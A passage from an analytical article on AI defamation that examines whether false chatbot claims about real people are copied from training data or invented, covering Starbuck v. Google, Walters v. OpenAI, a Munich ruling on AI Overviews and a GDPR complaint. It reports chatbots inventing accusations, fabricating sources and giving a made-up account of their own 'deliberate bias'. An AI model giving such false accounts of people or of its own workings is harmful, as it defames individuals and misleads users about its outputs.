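|---|---|---|
| Open corpus, such as Olmo's | Anyone | That a source is unlikely, if the search misses little |
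| Closed corpus | The developer | The same, but outsiders must trust the developer |
| Court-ordered inspection | The opposing side's lawyers and experts | It depends on what the developer hands over |
| Public substitute, such as Common Crawl | Anyone | Very little |
| Published summary of training data | Anyone | Nothing about a single claim |

Courts have ordered inspection of training data in copyright cases. The New York Times and other plaintiffs searched OpenAI's training data on machines that OpenAI provided. In November 2024 the newspaper's lawyers told the court that they and their experts had spent more than 150 hours searching, and that OpenAI's engineers had erased some of their results, apparently by accident.

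A defamation claimant could ask for much less, just every document that contains one name. A program that reads one gigabyte per second could search the smaller Olmo 3 model's 23.7 terabytes of pretraining text in under seven hours, without an index. A developer could hardly call that an unreasonable burden, although a common name would return a huge number of documents.

Disclosure laws give the public a description of the data but no way to search it. The EU's AI Act requires companies that release general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's template, companies list the main datasets and the top 10 percent of web domains by the amount of text collected, so a small personal blog would not appear. Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to post a high-level description of their datasets, including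 the sources or owners.

An auditor can still use such summaries to decide where to look. If one lists Common Crawl, the auditor can search the public copy for the blog post. If the post is there, the model was probably trained on it, but this isn't certain because developers filter what they download.

### What the courts have asked about origin

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in October 2025 over 22 statements by its chatbots, including claims that several women had accused him of sexual assault and that he had pleaded guilty after shooting a man in the leg. In July 2026, Delaware judge Meghan Adams denied Google's motion to dismiss in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). The ruling means only that Starbuck might win if his allegations prove true. Google did not argue that the statements were true, and it accepted for the purposes of the motion that a chatbot's output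 can be defamatory.

The origin of the statements came up in the ruling because it bears on what Google knew. Starbuck is a public figure, so he must prove *actual malice*, meaning that the people responsible at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. He argues that Google had notice because he wrote to its legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before the first of the 22 statements appeared on 14 August. He also alleges that the chatbot made up its sources, and Adams noted that courts have accepted fabrication as evidence of actual malice. But a model has no state of mind for a court to examine, so Starbuck will still have to show what people at Google knew.

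Google also argued that Starbuck should have explained how it could have fixed the problem, but Adams found no authority requiring this so early in the case. The issue is likely to return, since Adams's example of how Starbuck might prove malice involves employees who could have corrected the statements and did nothing. Whether employees could have corrected them depends partly on where the statements came from. The accusations against Starbuck vary a good deal, and some involve an ex-wife who does not exist. This looks more like invention than copying, although different questions could also explain the variation. If the model invented the accusations, deleting a document from its training data would not have helped.

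One of the accusations may have a different origin. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Starbuck had earlier sued Meta because its chatbot falsely placed him at the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He dropped that suit. Google's AI made the same false claim on four days in August 2025. The two companies' models might have drawn on the same page, or both might associate conservative activists with that day. Google's might also have drawn on news reports about the Meta suit.

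Part of Starbuck's evidence comes from the chatbot, which allegedly admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against him and to having given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Adams declined to disregard these admissions before any evidence had come in. The law professor Eugene Volokh, writing on The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), doubts that a chatbot's statements about the facts count as evidence at all. He is surely right when it comes to audits, because a model's account of where its claim came from is another output that may also be fabricated.

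In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the radio host Mark Walters sued because ChatGPT linked him to accusations of fraud and embezzlement. He lost in Georgia in May 2025. As Adams summarizes the case, OpenAI showed that it had presented disclaimers, and the court found that a reasonable reader in the recipient's position would not have believed the output. Walters argued that OpenAI had acted with malice because it marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it could hallucinate. The court replied that he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this particular output would probably be false. The court did not need to know where the claim came from, but its reasoning makes it hard for a public figure to win a case over a claim that a model has just invented, since nobody at the company can have seen it before. That no longer holds once someone complains to the company about the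 claim.

Whether a chatbot reproduced or fabricated a claim could conceivably matter more under Section 230, the US law that protects websites from liability for content that others provide. A company might try to rely on Section 230 if its chatbot repeated a blogger's sentence word for word, but it has no other author to point to if the chatbot invented the sentence. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), Volokh and the law professor Jane Bambauer discuss why Section 230 offers no protection for AI-generated content. Google did not raise Section 230 in its three arguments for dismissing Starbuck's case.

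The Munich court (LG München I) gave the most weight to where the claims came from. On 28 May 2026 it issued a preliminary injunction that forbids Google to repeat most of the claims about the publisher and a company it owns, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. Under the German rule the court applied, an injunction does not require fault. Google argued that it had only passed on what others had published, which would have made it responsible only after someone reported an obvious violation. The judges instead treated the overview as Google's own statement, partly because it used its own words and structure, but mainly because it contained claims that none of the linked pages made.

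The origin of the accusations also affected whom the publisher could sue. The judges pointed out that it could not sue the linked websites, since they had never made the accusations. Without a claim against Google, it would have had nobody to sue. The judges also wrote that Google could have compared the overview with its sources but did not, even after the publisher complained.

But the court also prohibited claims that may have had a source. Some, such as that the publisher ignored letters, may have come from customers' reviews, but Google had reformulated them as its own statements and had not shown that they were true. The law firm SKW Schwarz concludes more generally that when courts treat an output as the provider's own statement, the provider is in principle liable as if it had written the text.

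*German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (2026) reported in June that the ruling was not final and that Google said it would appeal. In a statement in The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), Google said its overviews are designed to "reflect" information that already exists on the web. They may be designed to do that, but the judges compared these overviews with the pages and found that they did not match.

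In copyright law, a match with an existing text can create liability, as it did in the song-lyrics case that Lemley and Cooper describe. The same Munich court decided the overview case, where the lack of a match helped to create liability.

Keene's suit, like Starbuck's, depends on notice. In September 2026 a federal judge let part of it proceed. Bot Mutiny reports that the amended complaint, filed in October, accuses Google of publishing further false statements as late as 28 September, about sixteen months after the first ones. The complaint also alleges that Google apologized privately and blamed an "unknown error" in its AI. These allegations are unproven, but if the apology is accurate, Google did not know where the false statements came from, which might help explain why its corrections failed.

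People can also turn to privacy law, though the Munich judges noted that the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, does not protect companies. In March 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT had falsely described as convicted of murdering two of his children. The story correctly gave the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town. This mixture resembles either a merged history or an invented one with real details inserted.

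The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and noyb's argument does not depend on how the error arose. But the error's origin affects what Holmen can demand. The GDPR entitles people to have false data about them corrected or erased, and a company can delete a document more easily than a pattern in a model's parameters. It also entitles them to any available information about where the data came from. For a fabricated claim, a truthful answer would be that there was no source, but few companies could establish that without an audit. Noyb asked the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and adjust the model, which would be sensible whatever the error's origin.

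### Liability without an origin, repair with one

There is a good case that origin should not affect liability. Marr loses patients because of the accusation whether the model copied it or made it up. People who repeat a libel do not generally escape responsibility by naming the person they heard it from, and the Munich judges applied similar reasoning to the claims that may have come from reviews. Excusing reproduced falsehoods would also reward secrecy, because only the developer can search the corpus and it could disclose a source, such as a blog post, only when that helped its defence. Marr would have to wait for an expensive inquiry that might establish the claim's origin with only 73 percent probability.

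The best reply is to accept all this and focus on fixing the error. Google argued in Munich that there was no longer a danger because its software had stopped showing the disputed text. The judges answered that the algorithms might show it again, and that Google had not signed an undertaking, backed by a penalty, to stop. If Google could have shown that the claim came from one misread page, and that it now checked overviews against their pages, the judges would have had some evidence about the risk of the claim reappearing. A changed answer alone shows little, since a model can answer the same question differently each time.

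The choice of repair also affects people outside the lawsuit. If one model learned the accusation against Marr from a blog post, other companies' models were probably trained on that post too, and a filter in one chatbot doesn't affect them. Correcting the post would help future versions of all these models. If the model instead invented the accusation from stories about other doctors, other doctors are at risk of similar accusations, and an order that protects only Marr does not fix the cause.

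A company arguably doesn't need attribution even for this, because it could block every accusation of misconduct against a private person unless a retrieved page supports it. This is a reasonable precaution, and it works wherever the claim came from, as long as no live page makes it. But it would also suppress some true and important statements, such as a warning about a doctor who really did falsify data, whenever the search failed to find the report. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how often the model invents such accusations, which would take an audit of many claims to find out.

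A court could first decide liability on the statement itself, as the Munich judges largely did, and then order a search of the training data, at the company's expense, when it has to choose a repair.
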